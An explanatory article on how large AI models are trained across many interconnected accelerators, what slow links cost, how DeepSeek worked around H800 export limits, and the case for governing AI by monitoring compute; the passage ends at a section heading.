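# Why large AI training runs need fast-linked accelerators, and whether this makes computing power a good place to monitor them

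## How a large model is trained on many chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its output. For the largest models, this takes so much arithmetic that developers divide the work among thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, which sit in data centres and constantly exchange data over very fast links. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, but Google designs its own, called the TPU. Accelerators linked to work together form a cluster, and the links are called the interconnect.

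Big clusters are expensive and look hard to hide, so many people have proposed that outsiders monitor AI development by tracking computing power. Some laws already impose duties based on how much computing was used to train a model. Whether such monitoring can work depends on how the chips share the work of training.

### One training step

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance.

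Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the network and compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, which gives a single number for the size of the error. In the backward pass, they work back through the network to calculate how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these values is called the gradient. In the update, an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so it cannot properly begin until the previous step has finished.

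The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company SK Telecom trained its model on about 10 trillion tokens over about 73 days, in batches that reached 75 million tokens. That works out to roughly 130,000 steps, or one about every 50 seconds. For nearly the whole run, each step used 1,536 accelerators.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip does them. The total for a whole training run is the model's training compute, and a short formula estimates it:

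C = 6ND

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass requires two calculations of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer, which adds 4 more.

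The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates the tokens in a text to one another. This hardly matters for texts of ordinary length. In a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the network only when texts are longer than about 64,000 tokens.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which requires a second, more important adjustment. In this design, some layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts"), and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). A.X K1 has 519 billion in total and 33 billion active, so its training compute is about 6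 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What the chips do at each stage

The first and simplest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text or other data. The chips repeat the step described above (forward pass, backward pass, update) without a break for weeks or months.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Each step has four phases: generating the attempts, scoring them, updating the weights, and copying the new weights to the chips that generate. Generation tends to take the most time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps on a model with 32 billion parameters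 and found that generation took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the answers included long reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project in which generation's share reached 81% for one model and 87% for another, partly because everything else had to wait for a few very long attempts.

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to arrange this work. The same chips can alternate between generating attempts and updating the model. Or the developer can split the chips into two pools, one for each task. Attempts and their scores then go to the updating pool, and new weights go back to the generating pool. The pools can wait for each other at every update, or they can run asynchronously, in which case the updating pool learns from attempts that a slightly older version of the model produced.

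Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. The chips first process the user's whole prompt at once, then produce the answer one token at a time. In the second stage, they spend much of their time fetching stored data from memory. Users' requests don't depend on each other, so separate copies of a model can serve the public without exchanging anything. The generating phase of RL is also inference, so training and inference partly overlap.

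### How many chips a run takes

Training compute, C, also equals the number of chips times the speed each one achieves times the length of the run, according to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The number of chips is therefore C divided by the product of the speed per chip and the length of the run.

Such calculations usually use NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, as their unit, and people often state computing capacity of all kinds in "H100-equivalents". The H100's rated peak is just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. No real training run reaches that peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta's Llama 3 reached 38–43% of it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) cites this range as typical of large language models. A reasonable estimate of an H100's speed in training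 is therefore 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. One H100 at that speed therefore does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days, and:

- a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s;
- a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000.

Time and chips trade off against each other, up to a point. Stretch the larger run to 180 days and 16,000 H100s will do. But runs rarely last longer than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, because hardware and methods go out of date in the meantime. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.)

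Newer chips reduce the number needed. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1.23 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from each GB300, a later Blackwell chip, when training DeepSeek-V3. If that speed held up in a full-size run, 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days would take about 9,400 GB300s, or 130 racks. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a larger run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the H100 working speed given earlier, that would take 145 days.

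These calculations are simple, but the results can easily be wrong in practice. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K1 on 1,024 H200s (H100s with more memory) for 75 days at 3.84 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips ran slower than that in tests on the real cluster, so the company added 512 more to stay on schedule.

### Dividing one model among many chips

Large models are trained on many chips both for speed and because one chip has too little memory, which is the stricter limit. During training the chips must hold the weights, the gradients, the optimiser's running records for each weight, and the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, NVIDIA's engineers put the total at about 12,865 GB, of which the weights are only 810 GB. An H200 chip holds about 140 GB, so training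 the model would take more than ninety of them for memory alone.

In **data parallelism**, several copies of the model each run a forward and backward pass on a different part of the batch. Before updating their weights, the copies combine their gradients so that they all make the same change and stay identical. This exchange is called synchronisation, and in ordinary training it happens at every step.

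**Model parallelism** splits a single copy over several chips. There are three main ways to do it:

- *By layer*, or pipeline parallelism. One group of chips holds the first layers, another the next few, and each passes its results down the line. To keep the later groups from standing idle, the software cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another.
- *By tensor.* Each large table of weights is itself cut up, and every chip multiplies by its own piece. The chips then have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, many times in each pass through the network. No other method needs such frequent exchange.
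- *By expert*, for mixture-of-experts models only. Different experts live on different chips. In every layer that has experts, each token's data travels to the chips holding the experts it needs, and the results travel back.

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers split each copy of the model 8 ways by layer and 8 ways by tensor and ran 64 copies in parallel, using 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 GPUs. SK Telecom split A.X K1 16 ways by layer and 8 ways by expert, so a full set of experts occupied 128 chips. The final cluster held twelve of these sets.

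The choice of split greatly affects how fast the chips run. SK Telecom's engineers had first tried splitting the model 8 ways by layer and 32 ways by expert, and each chip ran at 0.95 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With the later arrangement, each reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the same network. The engineers attributed the lower speed of the wider expert split mainly to the network.

### Four tiers of links

How fast two chips can exchange data depends mostly on how far apart they are.

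The fastest tier connects chips within a server or a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. In NVIDIA's current design, a rack holds 72 GPUs, and links called NVLink connect each GPU to all the others. NVIDIA gives NVLink's speed per GPU as 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's generation, 1,800 for Blackwell and 3,600 for Rubin, the newest. Rubin racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

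Data moving between racks crosses the data centre's own network. Each Rubin GPU gets 1.6 terabits per second on that network, according to NVIDIA, and each Blackwell Ultra GPU gets half as much, according to StorageReview. These figures can't be compared directly with NVLink figures, which are in bytes (eight bits each) and add up traffic in both directions, while network figures are in bits and count one direction. Measured the same way, a Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second within its rack and 1.6 beyond it, a ninth as much.

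The data-centre tier is often a network used only for training. In the two Meta research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe, which have 24,000 GPUs in total, one network carries storage and control traffic and a separate, faster one carries the gradients. The scheduling software starts all of a job's chips together, and one failed component can leave thousands of them idle.

Links between sites have no standard speed per chip, because all the chips at a site share whatever optical fibre the operator has rented or laid. Modern long-distance equipment sends roughly 400 to 800 gigabits per second on each colour of light, and a fibre carries dozens of colours. If 10,000 GPUs share a fibre carrying 30 terabits per second, each gets 3 gigabits per second, about one five-hundredth of what a Rubin GPU gets inside the building. The operator can raise this figure by paying for more fibre.

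Home internet is the slowest tier. A good connection offers about 1 gigabit per second, and many homes have much less, especially for uploads.

The last column of the table shows how long one copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights (810 GB) would take to cross a single link of each kind at full speed.

| Tier | Speed in one direction | Time to send 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack (Rubin) | 14.4 terabits/s per GPU | half a second |
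| Across a data centre (Rubin) | 1.6 terabits/s per GPU | 4 seconds |
| Between sites | 0.4–0.8 terabits/s per colour of light, shared by the whole site | 8–16 seconds, with nothing else on the line |
| Home internet | 1 gigabit/s on a good line | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Given enough time, training would produce the same result over any of these links. Slower links make training take longer and cost more, and the case for monitoring depends on how much. It depends on whether training at the largest scale would be too slow or expensive to be worthwhile without the fast tiers and, if so, whether that need could let an outsider detect the training.

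## Why training needs specialised chips and fast links

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies one large table of numbers, such as a layer's weights, by another, such as the data for a batch of tokens. Accelerators contain circuits called matrix units that do little else. An ordinary processor core multiplies a short row of numbers per instruction, while a matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers together at once, using each number it fetches many times. The H100's matrix units peak at nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 15 times the 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that its ordinary circuits reach in 32-bit arithmetic.

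The matrix units are only useful if memory can supply numbers fast enough. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from this memory, but it can still do about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

A job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. If the intensity is below about 300, an H100's matrix units are idle part of the time, waiting for data. Multiplying two square matrices with M rows and M columns takes 2M³ operations and moves 3M² numbers (two matrices in, one out), or 6M² bytes at two bytes each. The intensity is therefore M/3, and the chip can run at full speed only if M is at least about 900. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph,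 2024) calculates the break-even size as 896. Splitting a model over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, so it can slow the chips down even if the links between them are perfect.

The table compares two accelerators with a top gaming card and a large server CPU, using rounded figures from the manufacturers. The CPU's arithmetic speed is an estimate based on its clock speed and the width of its instructions.

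| Chip | Peak 16-bit arithmetic | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other chips, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 0.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 64 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (server CPU) | 0.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | several TB | 0.6 TB/s | 64 GB/s per slot |

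The CPU has plenty of memory but does about a fortieth of a B200's arithmetic. The gaming card launched at $2,000, while a B200 costs tens of thousands, so it offers at least as much arithmetic per dollar, but it has less memory and slower links. Holding Llama 3.1 405B in memory during training would take some 400 gaming cards, which would have to exchange data through PCIe, the standard expansion slot of a PC. NVIDIA has also sold data-centre chips that rely on PCIe. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used A100s of this kind, which could send each other about 32 GB/s, compared with about 300 GB/s in each direction for A100s with NVLink.

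How fast the links have to be depends on how the developer splits the work.

### Synchronising copies of a model

In data parallelism, suppose each copy of the model has N parameters and processes b tokens between synchronisations. Processing those tokens takes 6Nb operations, so a chip that holds a whole copy and achieves F FLOP/s takes 6Nb/F seconds.

The gradient has one value for each of the model's N parameters, so at two bytes per value it takes up 2N bytes. Chips usually combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce. They are arranged in a ring, and each divides its gradient into as many pieces as there are chips. At each step, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own values to that piece. After one trip round the ring, each chip holds one piece of the final sum, and a second trip copies the finished pieces to every chip. By then each chip has sent almost twice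 the size of the gradient, or about 4N bytes.

Dividing the data by the time gives the link speed at which communication just keeps up with arithmetic:

4N ÷ (6Nb/F) = (2/3) × F/b bytes per second

The size of the model cancels out. This also holds when a copy of the model is spread over many chips, because each chip does a fraction of the arithmetic and sends the same fraction of the gradient.

At F = 4 × 10¹⁴, the realistic speed for an H100, a copy of the model that processes one text of 4,096 tokens per step needs 65 GB/s per chip, or about 520 gigabits per second. That is more than the 400 gigabits per second each H100 usually gets on the data centre's network. In real runs, each copy processes many more tokens per step, which lowers the requirement. Llama 3's developers divided a batch of about 16 million tokens among 128 copies, or 125,000 tokens each, so each chip needed only about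 17 gigabits per second. The requirement is also proportional to the chip's speed, so a GB300 running at 1.23 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 52 gigabits per second for the same number of tokens per copy.

Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth, because every expert receives some tokens over a whole batch, so the gradient covers all the parameters and not only those active for a given token. To account for this, we multiply the formula's result by the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 this ratio is 671/37, or about 18, which raises the requirement from 17 to about 310 gigabits per second.

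An experiment by Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, provides a good check on the formula. (Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's training software.) They trained a model with 175 billion parameters using ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism in which chips also fetch weights from each other as they go. It moves more data than plain synchronisation, but its traffic depends on b in the same way. The engineers kept the batch fixed at 1,536 texts of 2,048 tokens and added GPUs, so each GPU's share of the tokens shrank:

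| GPUs | Tokens per GPU per step | Speed per GPU (10¹² FLOP/s) | Time to train on 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 8,192 | 144 | 90 days |
| 768 | 4,096 | 88 | 74 days |
| 1,536 | 2,048 | 44 | 74 days |

When the number of GPUs doubled from 768 to 1,536, the share and the speed per GPU both halved, as the formula predicts when links are the bottleneck. The extra GPUs therefore saved no time. On the same network, a layout that sent less data between servers reached 141 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU with 1,536 GPUs and would have finished in 23 days.

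Home internet connections would add very long delays to each training step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that the gradients of a model with 671 billion parameters fill 1.34 terabytes. Sending them once at 60 megabits per second, a modest home upload speed, would take about two days. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps, at about 20 seconds per step. If each step were followed by two days of sending, the run would last about 1,300 years.

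Developers can reduce this traffic by adding up gradients locally before sending them. If a company trains at two sites, each site can send the other only its total. For the link between the sites, b is then the number of tokens a whole site processes, so the required speed per chip falls sharply.

### Splitting a single layer

Suppose t chips share each layer through tensor parallelism. *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced the usual way to split a layer's weights, which requires the chips to combine their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

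Let h be the width of the layer, meaning how many numbers represent each token. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a standard layer takes 24h² operations per token in the forward pass, leaving aside a small term for attention. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 72h². Divided among t chips, the work takes 72h²/(tF) seconds per token.

Each of the four exchanges is an all-reduce of h numbers per token. Each chip sends almost twice that amount each time, so it sends about 8h numbers in total, or 16h bytes. (Narayanan and colleagues give the exact figure as 8h(t − 1)/t numbers.) The required speed is therefore:

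16h ÷ (72h²/(tF)) = (2/9) × tF/h bytes per second

The required link speed doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to that number. A larger batch therefore doesn't reduce the required speed, although it does in data parallelism. Only wider layers, fewer chips per layer or slower chips reduce it.

For eight H100s and a width of 16,384, the formula gives 43 GB/s per chip. That assumes the chips can send everything while they compute, which is hard to arrange because the next multiplication usually needs the combined result of the last one. If the chips have to stop and wait, keeping the wait to a tenth of the computing time requires links ten times as fast, about 430 GB/s. NVLink on an H100 provides 450 GB/s, while the data centre's network provides 50 GB/s, which would make each step nearly twice as long.

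The formula also explains why Narayanan and colleagues concluded from their tests that tensor parallelism generally works best within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers. Their servers held eight A100s each, and every GPU had a 25 GB/s connection to the network. For a model of GPT-3's width (12,288) running at the speed they measured, eight-way tensor parallelism needs about 20 GB/s, which NVLink handled easily. Sixteen-way parallelism would have spanned two servers and needed 40 GB/s, more than the network could carry.

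Splitting each layer across many chips makes training less efficient, even within a server. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compares layouts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. The best layout that split each layer across two chips reached 63% of the chips' peak speed, and the best that split each layer across eight reached 47%. Some of the loss probably came from each chip working on smaller matrices rather than from the links.

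Pipeline parallelism sends far less data between chips, because each group of chips passes on only h numbers per token in each direction. By the same kind of calculation, a group holding eight layers of width 16,384 needs about 1.4 gigabits per second per chip. However, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch. With p groups and a batch split into m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time, or 23% for 16 groups and 64 pieces. Better schedules reduce this idle time.

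### Stragglers, distance and batch size

All the chips have to finish a step before the next step can start, so one slow chip, called a straggler, delays all the others. Suppose each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of running late on a given step. With 1,000 chips, about 90% of steps would have no straggler, but with 16,000 chips, only about 20% would. Outright failures cause the same problem on a larger scale. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues ran automatic health checks on every server every five minutes, so that a crashed job would not restart on the same faulty machine.

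Distance adds a delay, called latency, even to the smallest message. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, measured delays of 2.8 to 5.6 microseconds for a small message between servers within a data centre. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, roughly a thousand times as long.

This delay would make tensor parallelism far too slow. A model with 100 layers requires 400 exchanges for each piece of the batch, so at 5 milliseconds per exchange the chips would spend at least 2 seconds waiting for signals. The delay hardly matters for data parallelism. It occurs only about twice per step, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, so it would add about 10 milliseconds to a 20-second step. Copies of a model can therefore be far apart if the links between them carry enough data, but the pieces of a single layer must be close together.

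Since data-parallel traffic falls as b rises, it may seem that developers could simply use enormous batches. But a batch is only a sample of the training data, and its gradient is an estimate of the best direction in which to move the weights. Beyond a certain point the estimate is already good, and extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) for the improvement from one step:

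improvement = (largest possible improvement) ÷ (1 + B₀/B)

Here B is the size of the whole batch and B₀ is the critical batch size. At B = B₀, a step achieves half the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises that only to two-thirds, so twice the arithmetic gives a third more progress per step. The critical size rises as the model improves, so larger batches make sense later in a run.

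Because the batch is limited, adding chips to run more copies of the model leaves fewer tokens for each copy and requires faster links. The batch also limits the number of copies. GPT-3's batch contained 1,536 texts, so data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 GPUs, but Narayanan and colleagues say the real run used about 10,000.

Well-built clusters lose little efficiency as they grow. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the chips' utilisation (the share of their peak speed they achieve) fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,000 GPUs to 16,000 with the same batch size. It attributes the drop to each copy of the model processing fewer tokens per batch. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that utilisation in ByteDance's training system fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the number of GPUs grew to 12,288.

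### How far current clusters can scale

Even with fast links, adding chips no longer works well beyond a certain size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model to find that size. For each size of training run, their program searches the possible ways of splitting the work and picks the fastest.

One analysis found two limits on three-month training runs using H100s. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a run becomes inefficient, defined as chips falling below 80% of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run is impossible with any number of chips.

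The second limit comes from latency. A model with N parameters is usually best trained on about 20N tokens, so with B tokens per batch it needs 20N/B steps. In each step the data must pass forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications each way, so each layer adds four delays. Epoch AI uses a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, which means a step takes at least about 4 milliseconds. Roughly 2 billion such steps fit in three months, enough to train a model of about 400 trillion parameters with about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

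These limits depend heavily on the assumptions, some of which are generous. In the model, chips never fail and the router always spreads tokens evenly among the experts. But larger batches could raise the limits, which in the simplified version grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Epoch AI estimates that if batches can grow as fast as one 2024 study found, chips will stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

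Several things have changed since 2024:

- Batches have grown. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used about 4 million tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million and A.X K1 up to 75 million. In the simplified model, going from 4 million to 63 million raises the limits about 250-fold. The same formula divides by how sparse the model is, so for one like DeepSeek-V3 the gain would be about 14-fold. Some of these tokens may also be past the point of diminishing returns.
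- NVLink now connects 72 GPUs instead of 8. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that if NVLink could connect any number of H100s, the efficiency limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Chips have sped up more than links. A GB300 trains about three times as fast as an H100, while NVLink and network speeds have only doubled. This lowers the limit. The same thing happened a generation earlier, when the H100's limit came out slightly below the A100's.

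The efficiency limit is probably well above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by now, though nobody seems to have published an updated estimate. Money is likely to run short at about the same scale. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 6 million H100s for three months and cost nearly $50 billion at the 2024 rental price the two researchers quote ($3.50 an hour). The largest run mentioned so far, Grok 4's, used about a fortieth as much computing.

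### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

US export rules accidentally created a test of how slower links affect training. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of links to other chips (600 GB/s, counting both directions). Chips with slower links therefore remained legal to export, however fast their arithmetic. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with its NVLink speed cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

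DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. NVLink nominally offered 200 GB/s in each direction, but about 160 GB/s was usable, according to Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek. V3's layers are about 7,000 numbers wide, and the formula for eight-way tensor parallelism gives about 100 GB/s at that width. With 160 GB/s available, chips split that way would have spent more than 60% as long exchanging data as computing.

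DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism in training. It split the model 16 ways by layer and 64 ways by expert, spreading each full copy of a layer's experts over eight servers. This replaced one kind of heavy traffic with another, because tokens had to travel between servers to reach their experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a ratio of computing time to communication time of about 1:1, so without further measures the chips would have been idle about half the time.

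The engineers attacked this in several ways:

- They wrote a new pipeline schedule, called DualPipe, which feeds pieces of the batch in from both ends of the pipeline. While a chip computes on one piece, it exchanges data for another, and this hides nearly all the communication. Idle time in the pipeline came to about 2 seconds in each 20-second step.
- They changed the model itself. Each token uses eight experts, which could be on eight different servers, but the router may only choose experts on four. A token's data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.
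- They sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which halved that part of the traffic.
- They set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage communication.

DeepSeek's chips reached 43.7% of their peak 16-bit speed, compared with 38–43% for Llama 3 on unrestricted H100s. DeepSeek's engineering clearly made a large difference, since SK Telecom's engineers lost nearly two-thirds of their chips' speed when they tried a wide expert split on better hardware. DeepSeek's main training stages took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

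The comparison with Llama 3 makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, though. V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so 43.7% of the 16-bit peak overstates how fully V3 used the hardware. DeepSeek also set aside 15% of the chip's cores for communication. An H100 would have needed some of these too, so the slower NVLink tied up at most 15% of the cores.

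The H800 was also a mild test of training with slow links, because NVIDIA had slowed only the links inside a server. Each GPU still had its own 400-gigabit connection to the network, and even the reduced NVLink was 1,600 times as fast as a good home connection. DeepSeek's success shows that skilled engineers can work around a halving of speed in the fastest links, but it is weak evidence about whether training over the internet would work.

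In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the threshold for link speed with thresholds for total arithmetic performance and performance per unit of chip area, which covered the H800. The cap on link speed had failed to keep DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, from training a competitive model, but limits on chip supply may have held it back more. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

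Huawei has the opposite problem, with slower chips but excellent links. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators through a single fast optical network. Each chip is about a third as fast as an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the whole system could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. It would use about four times as much electricity, or more than twice as much per operation. Fast links can therefore make up for weak chips if the developer has enough chips and power. Huawei's engineers also drew on DeepSeek's methods for running its models on H800s, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes as a reference for running them on Huawei's system.

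### What slow links cost

The two formulas show how much slow links delay training. If a chip needs 17 gigabits per second and gets only 1, each step takes 17 times as long. The table assumes H100s running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, synchronisation at every step, and communication that overlaps perfectly with computing. It ignores latency, which would make the last row much worse.

| How the work is split | Speed needed per chip | Data-centre network (400 Gbit/s) | Good home line (1 Gbit/s) | Modest home upload (60 Mbit/s) |
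|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 125,000 tokens per copy | 17 Gbit/s | no slowdown | 17 times slower | 280 times slower |
| The same, for a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 | 310 Gbit/s | no slowdown | 310 times slower | 5,200 times slower |
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips, width 16,384 | 350 Gbit/s | no slowdown | 350 times slower | 5,800 times slower |

The run of 10²⁵ FLOP from the previous section needs about 2,900 H100s for a hundred days, which costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If each chip had a 1-gigabit line instead of a data-centre network, the run would take more than four and a half years and cost about $240 million in the mildest case in the table. Adding chips wouldn't help, because each copy of the model would then get fewer tokens and need a faster link.

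Fast links are cheap by comparison. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a data-centre network costs about $4,400 per GPU for a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, and about $7,500 per GPU for a larger design that connects 65,536. An H100 has typically sold for around $30,000, so the network adds roughly 15–25% to the price of the chips. A developer who can buy the chips openly therefore has good reason to buy the network too.

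A developer who wants to avoid a single large cluster may accept a slower run. The developer can also reduce the traffic in the table's data-parallel rows by synchronising the copies of the model less often. If the copies synchronise once every hundred steps, average traffic falls a hundredfold, and a 1-gigabit line is more than enough for the first row. The tensor-parallel traffic stays the same, so each copy still needs a group of chips with fast links between them.

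## The case for watching large clusters

Because slow links make large training runs so costly, developers gather their chips in large clusters, which governments or other outside auditors could track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the fullest cases for doing so. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things that go into a model. They argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it has four useful properties.

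### Four properties of computing power

The table shows the authors' ratings of each input and of the resulting trained model. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
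| Supply chain concentration | high | low | medium | medium | high |

Large clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space and use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes, not counting cooling and networking. The building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and a power supply. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Data is much easier to hide. The 10 trillion tokens that SK Telecom used to train A.X K1 amount to about 40 terabytes of text, which fits on a few hard drives.

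The authors acknowledge that detection has gaps. An owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial building, although nobody was known to have done this with a large AI cluster when they wrote. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can stop others from using it. Anyone who wants to use an accelerator has to own it or rent it from an owner who can unplug it. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

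An inspector can measure a cluster's computing power by counting its chips and looking up how fast each one is. The total limits how much training the cluster can do in a given time. At a realistic working speed, 100,000 H100s can finish at most three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. An inspector could not work out a similar limit from a list of a company's researchers, because talent is harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, are a poor measure because they vary between fields and favour older scientists.

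Finally, only a few companies can supply the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needed to print the finest patterns on a chip. Competitors can't easily catch up, since these machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

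The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties. With sales records from NVIDIA and TSMC, a regulator could estimate how many chips exist and who first bought them, even if some of the buildings that housed them were hidden. But buyers can pass chips on. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that NVIDIA chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Chinese developers can also buy chips from Huawei, and an American regulator cannot demand Huawei's sales records.

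### Why watch training

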